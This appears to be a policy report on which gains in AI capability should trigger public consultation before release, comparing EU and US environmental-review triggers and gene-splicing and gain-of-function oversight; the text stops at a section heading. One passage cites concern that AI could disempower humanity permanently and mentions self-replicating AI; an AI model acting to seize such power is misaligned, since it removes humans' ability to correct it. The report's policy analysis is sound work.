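# Which Increases in AI Capability Should Require Public Consultation Before Release

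## What a consultation trigger is and why one is proposed

A consultation trigger is a condition, set in advance in law or policy, that requires public consultation before a project goes ahead. Planners and regulators have long used similar conditions. For example, a large road scheme or a genetically modified crop can trigger a procedure that a smaller or more familiar project would not.

Artificial intelligence has almost nothing comparable. A company that has trained a more capable model decides whether to release it, usually after running its own tests and sometimes after a government has tested it too. Researchers, campaigners, members of parliament and, in November 2026, the heads of OpenAI have argued that wider society should have a part in such decisions. If it should, someone has to decide which changes in a model's abilities make consultation compulsory, because new models appear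 too often for the public to deliberate over each one.

In this report, a capability increase is a gain in what a model can do. Release means making a model available to anyone outside its developer, whether selected partners, paying customers, or everyone through downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with the hardware can use to run it). Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without release, and a trigger tied to release does not cover it.

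A trigger is the whole condition that makes a procedure compulsory, while a threshold is the value or finding at which that condition is met. For example, the European Union's AI Act gives a developer extra duties once the computation used to train a model passes 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The trigger is training computation above a set amount, and the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

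Public consultation here means a process in which people outside the developer and its regulator receive information, have time to respond and get a reasoned reply, all before the decision on release. An opinion poll is not a consultation in this sense, and neither is a comment form that opens after launch.

### The ladder of involvement

Consultation is one of several ways to involve outsiders, and writers on AI often fail to distinguish them. The most limited is public notice, in which a developer tells people what it has built and what dangers it found. In 2025, for example, Google disclosed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the company's own early-warning level for skill at cyberattacks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had chosen the level, judged whether the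 model had reached it and decided what to do next.

A US executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government up to 30 days to test a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

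Expert review lets independent specialists examine a developer's evidence, but in AI the developer largely sets the terms. In late November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne complained to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that the AI company Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's publication about the company's safety work (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

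The closest AI example of consultation concerns thresholds in general, not any particular release. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, posed six questions that anyone could answer in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The strongest form of public involvement is a veto, where a project cannot proceed without public agreement. No AI regime has one, though a campaign described below asks for something close to it.

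A higher rung does not necessarily include the lower ones. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Government testing can therefore happen without public notice, and a rule that promises only "oversight" above some threshold could mean any rung on the ladder.

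### When a gain in capability becomes an escalation

Most improvements change little for people who do not use the model. If a new version writes tidier code or translates Finnish better, its customers can judge the change. A gain becomes an escalation when it changes who bears a risk, how large the risk is, or whether anyone can undo the release. For example, if a coding model becomes good enough to break into hospital computers, patients bear a new risk even if they have never used the model.

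A risk can grow without exposing more people to it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a company whose release adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Whoever approves that release accepts the extra risk on everyone's behalf, knowingly or not. A company can undo a release by cutting off access if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

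How a developer measures the gain also matters, because the most common comparison, with an earlier system, can mislead. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. That ratio would be the same if success rose from 1% to 4.3% or from 20% to 86%, but only the second increase would alarm a security officer. The gain also came from having agents work together, so a trigger that applies only to newly trained models might not cover it.

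A comparison with people is easier for the public to grasp. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Below that level, outperforming people is a weaker sign of danger, since computers have been better than every human at chess for decades without hurting anyone.

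A developer can also test whether a model can perform a fixed dangerous task, such as carrying out a damaging cyberattack without human help. This comes closest to measuring the harm that people outside the company could suffer, and the threshold doesn't change as competitors advance. However, it only covers dangers that someone has anticipated and built a test for.

### The argument, premise by premise

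The case for consultation starts from the claim that some releases expose people to risks they did not choose. Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, call cyberattack, biological weapons and self-replicating AI "risks to all of us", and conclude that private companies must not decide alone what is safe enough.

Bystanders have a strong claim to a say in a product's release when the possible harm is large and money could not repair it, and a much weaker one otherwise. Nearly every product endangers bystanders, and carmakers do not consult pedestrians before launching a faster car. Instead, the law sets some standards, and when a driver hits someone, a court makes somebody pay. But courts can do that only if they can trace the harm and the culprit can afford to pay, and an engineered epidemic would probably meet neither condition. In other industries, governments do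 not leave large imposed risks to the courts alone. Koessler and colleagues note that US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours.

The second premise is that how much risk to accept is a value judgement. Here the distinction between two sorts of threshold matters. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate the probability, but no measurement will tell them where "unacceptable" begins. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. (Usage varies, and some writers count the safeguards around the model as part of the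 threshold.)

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on acceptable risk. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is too much. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm and work out at which ability the risk would pass that limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers extra safeguards. The first step requires a value judgement, because somebody must weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and choose how to treat uncertainty about all of these. The remaining steps are technical, so the public has most to contribute on the level of risk, even if a capability test triggers the consultation.

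People who lack the technical knowledge to evaluate a model can still say which benefits would justify which dangers, and how cautious a government should be when its experts disagree. A consultation that asked those questions would be worth having, though a sceptic can object that the public knows too little to contribute. A second objection, that asking people to accept a probability is pointless when nobody can estimate it, is hard to dismiss. Koessler and colleagues call AI risk estimates highly unreliable, which is why they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A consultation that asked the public what probability of harm to accept would therefore not be worth having.

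Third, release is hard to reverse. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes open-weight models as difficult to control once released. It lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the British framework. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, raises a much more extreme concern, that AI could become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake.

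Release is fully irreversible for downloadable weights but only partly so for hosted models. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it at any time, and can fairly argue for many releases that people give better-informed opinions about a product they have tried. But withdrawal cannot undo a data theft that the model has already helped someone commit. This difference is a reason for a trigger to take account of the form of release as well as the model's abilities.

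The last premise is that consultation can change the decision. It can when there are real alternatives to choose from, such as a delay, access for vetted partners only, or a hosted service in place of downloadable weights, but not when the company has already announced a launch date and regards the consultation as publicity.

The strongest objection is that elected governments already supply the public's consent. The Commons MPs take roughly this view, writing that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with researchers and industry informing them. Koessler and colleagues likewise call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. On this view, there is little reason to add a few hundred self-selected respondents to a decision that millions of voters have delegated.

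One answer is that voters have not delegated this decision, because in most cases no government makes it. The same MPs' list of ten gaps includes the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, or to restrict or halt their deployment. The US order gives officials no power to block a release. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so a British voter's consent, however it is expressed, does not bind them. Elections and consultations are also compatible. US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their risk thresholds in the 1980s, but still made the decision themselves. The objection would be much stronger in a country whose government could block a release. Even there, ministers would need to find out what risks people will accept, and a general election every few years is an imprecise way to do that.

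None of this settles whether a consultation could keep up with the pace of releases, or work around evidence that has to stay secret.

### Who has called for public agreement

The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

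Taken literally, the second condition gives the public a veto over development, which comes before release. The statement does not define buy-in or name anyone to measure it. The campaign's evidence is a US poll reported by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current course of unregulated development. The 64% were endorsing the scientific condition, and someone can want scientists to agree first without wanting to be consulted personally. Bengio's comment in the same release, that the public needs "a much stronger say", supports consultation more directly than the poll does.

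Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty that would implement a prohibition by limiting training computation. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues quote the buy-in condition at the outset, but governments would run the scheme.

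More recently, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they believe society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Society might decide through a legislature, a regulator or a consultation, which would give the public very different amounts of influence.

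On the same day, Burnham presented four principles for AI to a parliamentary committee. Byrne records them as human control at every level, openness to governments and the public about risks, independent verification of how developers manage those risks, and AI for good. On the ladder, these principles amount to public notice and expert review. The Prime Minister did not propose consulting the public before a release.

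### What experts think about the public's role

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on expert opinion. It was a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and researchers at Oxford. They invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's AI network, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. About a quarter of respondents worked in academia, and slightly smaller shares in the public sector, private companies and civil society. They rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 headings, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and could skip any question.

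Several of the statements concerned who should set thresholds, and who should have input.

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations should give input | 1.28 |
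| Intergovernmental organisations should give input | 1.19 |
| AI companies should give input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |

The experts firmly rejected leaving the matter to companies and were less supportive than one might expect of leaving it to governments. They wanted the public involved but ranked it last of the six groups, below companies. Some warned in their comments that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to give meaningful input.

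The experts agreed strongly (1.49) that a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold should scrutinise it further before deployment. Their average response to a strict rule against deploying such a model was 0.00, mainly because they distrusted current estimates of risk. These results modestly support triggers that start a procedure over triggers that impose a ban. Schuett and colleagues asked about public input into setting thresholds, not about consulting people before a release, so the results do not support consultation itself. They also caution that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool and may have implied that they are.

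Alongside the survey, the team analysed the OECD's public consultation, which ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Of the 45 participants, 26 thought limits on training computation should complement other kinds of threshold. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to identify thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

These responses do not represent the public well. At least three participants had also answered the expert survey, and the document participants recommended most often, eleven times, was *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Schuett co-wrote. The open invitation on a technical subject had mostly reached people who already worked on it. To get meaningful answers about a real release, organizers would have to find the people who bear the risk and explain the question to them.

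### Four tests for a trigger

The surveyed experts also gave their highest score, 1.56, to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify any threshold. They agreed (1.20) that people will game a measure once it becomes a target. Concerns like these and the argument for consultation suggest four tests that a trigger should pass.

1. Somebody can determine before release whether the model meets it. Training computation passes, because the developer knows the total when training ends, whereas "causes serious harm" fails because nobody knows until afterwards.
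2. It picks out changes in which the public has a stake. A finding that a model can help a novice make a pathogen passes, and a record score in a mathematics competition does not.
3. It is hard to avoid. "A 20% improvement on the previous model" fails, since a developer could release the same gain in four small steps.
4. Models meet it rarely enough for each consultation to be done properly. "Any improvement in capability" fails, because by 2025 companies were announcing one nearly every week.

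## Environmental review, triggered by project size and significance

Governments have used triggers for environmental review since the United States passed its law in 1969. What is now the European Union followed in 1985. The European trigger is mainly a list of project types, many with a size threshold. The American trigger depends on the word "significantly", which officials have to interpret for each proposed mine, bridge or forest plan.

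### Europe's two lists

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014) requires member states to assess any project likely to have significant environmental effects before approving it. The directive sorts projects into two lists.

Projects on the first list, Annex I, always need an assessment. Many entries have a size threshold, such as thermal power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts, or farms with more than 3,000 places for production pigs. Others have none. A motorway needs an assessment whatever its length, and so does a nuclear power station whatever its output. (Genetically modified crops fall under separate EU rules.)

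Annex II lists smaller versions of the same projects, along with others, such as wind farms and theme parks, that may or may not do much damage. National authorities screen these projects, using a short first review to decide whether each one needs the full procedure. They can examine each case or set their own thresholds. In a case-by-case review, the developer describes the project and its likely effects, and the authority normally has 90 days to decide. It must consider how sensitive the location is, how probable and reversible the damage would be, and how the effects add to those of other projects. It must then publish its decision with the main reasons, even when it decides against an assessment.

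Under Annex II, an Annex I project built mainly to test a new method and used for no more than two years goes to screening instead of straight to assessment.

When the full procedure applies, the developer writes a report on the likely effects, the measures to limit them and the reasonable alternatives it studied, with a summary for non-specialists. The public then has at least 30 days to comment on the report, while "all options are open" to the authority. If the project could harm a neighbouring country, people there must get a chance to comment too.

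The authority must take the results of the consultation into account, but it can still approve a project that every respondent opposed. It must publish the main reasons for its decision, summarise the comments and explain how it dealt with them. Environmental groups and other members of the public with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision in court. People therefore get information, time to respond and a reasoned reply, which are the essentials of consultation.

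Member states can exempt projects that serve only defence or civil emergencies. They can also skip public consultation on a project adopted by a specific act of national legislation, provided they still meet the directive's objectives. This second exemption gives some support to the view that elected representatives can consent on the public's behalf, but only when they have voted on the project itself.

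### Splitting projects to avoid a threshold

Size thresholds are easy to evade. If peat extraction of 50 hectares or more requires an assessment, a company that wants to dig 90 hectares can apply for two projects of 45.

Ireland's thresholds for Annex II projects left this option open. Ireland required assessments for peat extraction from 50 hectares, new forests above 70 hectares and some land reclamation from 100 hectares. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Ireland to the European Court of Justice, which ruled on the case in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999).

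The Commission presented evidence that no peat project in Ireland had ever gone through an assessment, although new machinery had turned small-scale digging into an industry. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, a site of recognised scientific interest, digging began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares. It had spread to more than 50 by 1996, when the question of whether it needed an assessment was first raised. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 recent reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. Bulldozers had levelled limestone pavement, and holy wells and ancient field systems had disappeared, but none of the projects had been assessed.

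As far as the evidence showed, little of this was deliberate evasion. Ireland argued that the Commission had not proved any abuse of the thresholds. The court replied that the Commission didn't need to, because the wording of the Irish rules was itself at fault, and enforcing a law meant to prevent damage should not require damage to happen first.

The court faulted Ireland for looking only at size, since even a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place. It also found that Ireland had done nothing to stop developers from splitting projects, or to account for the combined effect of many small ones. New forests could cover a whole protected area if different developers each planted less than 70 hectares.

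Ireland argued more convincingly that an assessment would cost more than the turf a rural household cuts for its own fire. The court's suggested remedy can accommodate such cases, because it lets a country set several thresholds, with stricter ones for sensitive locations or more damaging kinds of project.

The Commission lost on one point. The judges accepted that the unrestrained growth of sheep farming in the west of Ireland could harm the environment, but the Commission had not shown that grazing sheep was a "project", so the directive did not apply. A trigger that depends on a distinct event can miss harm that builds up gradually.

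A trigger is also hard to enforce once the event has happened. In *European Commission v Ireland* (2019), the Commission asked the European Court of Justice for financial penalties over an Irish wind farm built without a prior assessment.

### The American tiers

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Federal actions include projects that an agency carries out, funds or approves, so a private mine comes under the Act if it needs a federal permit. NEPA is purely procedural, so an agency can report that a project will do severe damage and still approve it.

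Because the Act sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", agencies sort their actions into three tiers. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as routine maintenance. The agency checks for extraordinary circumstances and goes ahead if it finds none. At the Department of the Interior, these circumstances include unique or unknown environmental risks. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for actions whose effects are not significant or whose significance is unknown. An environmental impact statement is the full study for actions with significant effects.

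| Tier | Estimated number a year | Share of the total | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | About 100,000 | 91% | Usually a few days |
| Environmental assessment | Over 10,000 | 9% | 9.6 months on average at the Department of Transportation, 2021–2023 |
| Environmental impact statement | About 127 | 0.1% | Median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024 |

The first two counts are old estimates, from 2011 and 2016, which the Department of the Interior's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) still uses because nobody keeps a regular tally. The third is the yearly average of the 1,903 statements counted in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises on NEPA. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny estimate that full statements make up 1% of about 50,000 decisions a year. That would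 mean 500 statements a year, far more than the Council counted, so the true share is probably below 1%.

Environmental review has also become faster. The median time for a full environmental impact statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when agencies finished 41% of statements within two years. But 15 of the statements in the Council's data took between 13 and 14 years. Interior puts the average cost at just under $2 million, based on a 2003 estimate adjusted for inflation.

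### How the United States cut back public comment

Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to set deadlines and page limits for reviews. Agencies now have two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an environmental assessment, according to the Council on Environmental Quality, though they can extend a deadline by as long as they need to finish the work. Interior's rules now limit impact statements to between 150 and 300 pages. The median statement had reached 490 pages in 2016, according to the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank critical of the process.

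In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which had told every agency how to apply the National Environmental Policy Act. The Council withdrew the regulations, effective that April, and *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the decision. Each agency now follows its own procedures. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" over their environmental reviews. The justices complained that a modest procedural requirement had become a roadblock, and that agencies afraid of lawsuits were writing ever longer environmental impact statements.

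The public lost its guaranteed chance to comment on drafts. The 1978 regulations required agencies to invite comments both when they decided what to study and when they had a draft statement, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations*. The 2023 amendments require agencies to invite comments only with the notice of intent, which announces that an agency is about to prepare a statement. This is now the only point at which the Department of Agriculture must invite comments, according to WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026). Department officials can choose whether to publish a draft, and they don't have to answer every comment individually.

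Some agencies still invite more public comment than they have to. By contrast, Interior's emergency procedure for energy projects allows an environmental assessment in 14 days with no public comment, and a full impact statement in 28 days with comment optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. Environmental groups are suing Interior over its wider changes, arguing that public involvement has become "non-existent or, at best, entirely discretionary", according to Fortozo's *Interior rescinds 80% of NEPA regulations*.

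A notice of intent reaches people early, which is good, but it comes before the agency has published its analysis. People can suggest what the agency should study but have no right to respond to its findings, so the compulsory part of the American procedure is now closer to public notice than to consultation.

American policy on small projects has also moved away from Europe's. Under the Council's September 2025 guidance, agencies need not analyse the effects of other projects separate in time or place, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). A review that looked at each project alone could miss a gradual loss of bogland from many small digs, as in the Irish case.

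### Whether comments change decisions

The Council took comments on withdrawing the central regulations and received about 108,000 submissions. Some 90,000 were form letters, and only about 457 were unique. None changed the Council's conclusion. The Department of Agriculture's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026) records about 5,000 identical letters among 6,075 submissions. The department's new rules had already taken effect when it asked for comments. It changed some details in response but kept its main decision. Commenters asked Interior for sections on how agencies share the work of a review, and it added them.

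Research on other federal rules suggests the same. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a study of about 1,000 mass comment campaigns on 21 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2012 and 2016. The agency replied to most comments, but the campaigns did not produce substantive changes. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen* reports that requests for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time, while requests for a different policy did so much less often.

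This evidence concerns national rules, where an administration has often already made up its mind. A dispute over where to put a road is different, because residents may know about a flood or a footpath that the engineers missed, and the agency can move the road. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (2025), which examined 108 impact statement processes, says that the right to comment on government decisions "makes a difference". Comments seem more likely to improve a project than to stop it, and thousands of identical letters add very little.

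### How much delay is due to review

Critics of NEPA can point to serious delays. ACORE, a renewable energy trade body, cites research that found that impact statements were among the largest sources of delay for a group of major projects and took as long as nine years. Some of those delays harm the environment. The R Street Institute's *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays* found that 42% of the Energy Department's active NEPA projects involved clean energy, transmission or conservation, compared with 15% for fossil fuels.

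Defenders of environmental review, such as the Center for Progressive Reform, reply to critics that it is rarely the main reason a project is late. The Center also notes that up to 98% of decisions avoid a full impact statement. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the few projects that need a statement include many of the largest.

The official timings can't settle the argument, because they run from the notice of intent to the final statement and include any period when work stopped, perhaps after the developer changed its plans or the money ran out. The Council did not try to identify the causes. Some of the delay comes after the review is over. The Council found that agencies typically took another 2.8 months to decide after finishing a statement, although the rules required them to wait only 30 days.

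Faster reviews may not save time if they lead to more lawsuits. The R Street Institute reports that agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face litigation as others, and that longer preparation was associated with more victories in court. This does not prove that haste causes lawsuits, since forestry may simply attract more of them, but it suggests that an agency can lose in court the time it saved on the review. *Seven County* should reduce that risk for agencies by making their reviews harder to overturn, but it also leaves the public with less power to challenge a poor one.

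### The four tests

A European developer knows the heat output of its power station before building it, so it can easily tell whether the project meets an Annex I threshold. It is harder to tell whether a project will "significantly" affect the environment, because someone has to predict the effects before deciding whether to study them. This is partly why the American system has a middle tier.

Significance is better, however, at picking out what matters to the public, because it is directly about harm and size is only a proxy for it, as the Irish bogs showed. Europe responded by keeping the size thresholds for the clearest cases and using judgement for the rest.

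Both triggers can be avoided. In Europe, the main risk is that developers split projects to stay below the size threshold, which the 1999 judgment made harder. In the United States, officials can widen the exclusions, and the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) celebrates 195 categorical exclusions that agencies have adopted since January 2025. The American system does very well on the last test, rarity. Screening removes nearly everything else, which leaves about 127 full statements a year, a manageable number for the whole federal government.

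### An AI version of the two lists

Suppose a country required official consent for the release of frontier models and copied the European structure. It would always consult the public on:

- downloadable weights for a frontier model, because nobody can recall them;
- any model that can carry out a damaging cyberattack without human help, or guide an untrained person through making a pathogen;
- any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, which is the closest AI equivalent to a power station's megawatts.

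A second list would go to screening:

- upgrades to a model already on sale, including new tools and new ways for copies of it to work together;
- the opening of a model to the public after a period with selected partners only;
- short trials, on the developer's own servers, of a model that would otherwise be on the first list.

To prevent companies from splitting a large upgrade into small ones, the law would compare each upgrade with the last model on which the public was consulted. Suppose that model succeeded in 20 of 100 standard test attacks, none damaging enough for the first list, and a gain of 20 points makes consultation compulsory. The company then releases four upgrades, which score 26, 32, 38 and 44. Each gains only six points on the one before, so a rule based on the previous version would never apply. But the fourth upgrade scores 24 points more than the original model, so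 it needs a consultation. The regulator could still call in the second upgrade if all its new successes were against hospital systems, just as a small dig on a rare bog can need an environmental assessment.

Cumulative effects like those in the Burren would be harder to address. Ten companies could each release a modest model that adds little to the danger alone, and no single company's record would show the combined effect. The regulator could consult once on the whole class of models. It would also need to decide when a hosted model that changes a little every week counts as a new release. Otherwise, gradual updates would escape the law, as sheep grazing did.

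None of this would work without the consent requirement. In both Europe and the United States, environmental consultation informs a decision that a public authority must make. American officials currently have no such decision to make about a new AI model, so even with a well-designed pair of lists, the public's comments would go to a company that was free to ignore them.

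## Gene splicing and gain-of-function research, triggered by type of experiment

A biology laboratory can create a serious danger without building anything large, so a size threshold like those in environmental law would miss it. Governments and funders have instead based oversight on the type of experiment. In the 1970s, this approach gave a panel of residents in one American city a say over gene splicing. US officials now use the same approach for research that makes viruses and bacteria more dangerous, but they review individual projects largely in private.

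### The pause, Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, joins genetic material from different organisms and puts it into a living cell, often a bacterium. In July 1974, soon after the technique became practical, biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One might have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would have linked genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. No accident had happened, but nobody knew how likely one was.

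In February 1975, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should still wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one for the most dangerous work. They also set levels of biological containment, such as EK2, which required bacteria too weak to survive for long outside the laboratory. A scientist could usually work out the right level from what went into an experiment, such as the source of the DNA, without guessing the result.

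Asilomar also drew public attention to the risks. Berkeley, San Diego and Cambridge, Massachusetts, then sought to regulate the research at their local universities, according to the National Library of Medicine.

### The Cambridge board

The city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held a hearing on gene splicing on the day the NIH guidelines came out. Professors testified, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

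The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up an Experimentation Review Board. Some people wanted it to include supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. According to City of Cambridge records, Sullivan rejected that idea because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. The Harvard Crimson reported that he appointed nine lay residents and gave them two months. Later accounts give the number as seven or eight.

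The board included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had experience in biology research. They met twice a week for four months, twice as long as planned, and heard both sides as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions.

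The city council adopted the recommendations on 7 February 1977. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight members in voting for the board's version, according to Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever funded them. It also required:

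- a safety manual and compulsory training for laboratory staff;
- a seat on each institution's safety committee for at least one community representative with no ties to the institution;
- EK2 bacteria for all P3 experiments;
- investigation of any unusual illness among laboratory workers.

A permanent city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure. The city banned any experiment that needed stricter containment than P3 (physical) with EK2 (biological).

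The board does not prove that lay people will always reach a sensible verdict. Cambridge Day notes that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument as well as the better data, and a panel of beginners might struggle to tell a polished argument from good data. But the board did more than approve the experts' proposals, since several of its conditions went beyond the national rules. The Harvard Crimson also reported praise for its work from scientists on both sides, including George Wald, a prominent opponent of the research, and Matthew Meselson, the head of Harvard's biochemistry department.

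The task was manageable because the board considered a whole class of experiments once, leaving individual proposals to a specialist committee, and because the city could call the board back when circumstances changed. The council did so in 1980 because companies wanted to use gene splicing in manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

### Bird flu and the 2014 funding pause

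Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for, and perhaps to prepare vaccines.

The modern argument began in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases in much the same way as people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts who advise the US government, first asked journals to leave out key details but later accepted revised papers, which appeared in 2012. That year the government adopted a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The policy applied to 15 pathogens and toxins and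 seven kinds of experimental effect.

In 2014, federal laboratories had some alarming accidents. Staff sent live anthrax to another laboratory, believing it was dead, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. That October, the government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects.

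During the pause, officials commissioned a study of risks and benefits and sought advice from NSABB and others. In 2016, NSABB concluded that a small subset of the research needed extra review. It also recommended an advisory body designed for public engagement and a way to oversee dangerous research regardless of who paid for it.

### What "reasonably anticipated" means

In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, introduced a review framework for proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and an enhanced one as the result of increasing either trait. Naturally occurring viruses did not count as enhanced, and the framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

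A scientist proposed the work, and NIH reviewed its scientific merit. If NIH wanted to fund it, its staff decided whether the proposal met the definition. A group of specialists from across HHS could review only the proposals that NIH then referred to them, and their recommendation was not binding.

The whole system therefore depended on the words "reasonably anticipated", and HHS did not set a standard for interpreting them. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites an expert who pointed out that some people could read the phrase as more likely than not, and others as certain. HHS officials admitted that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance, telling staff to include borderline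 cases.

Better drafting would help, but someone would still have to predict the result of an experiment, and scientists often run one because they don't know what will happen. The people who make the first prediction also have reasons to be optimistic, since the researcher wants the grant and the funder has already decided the science is good.

### Four projects in eight years

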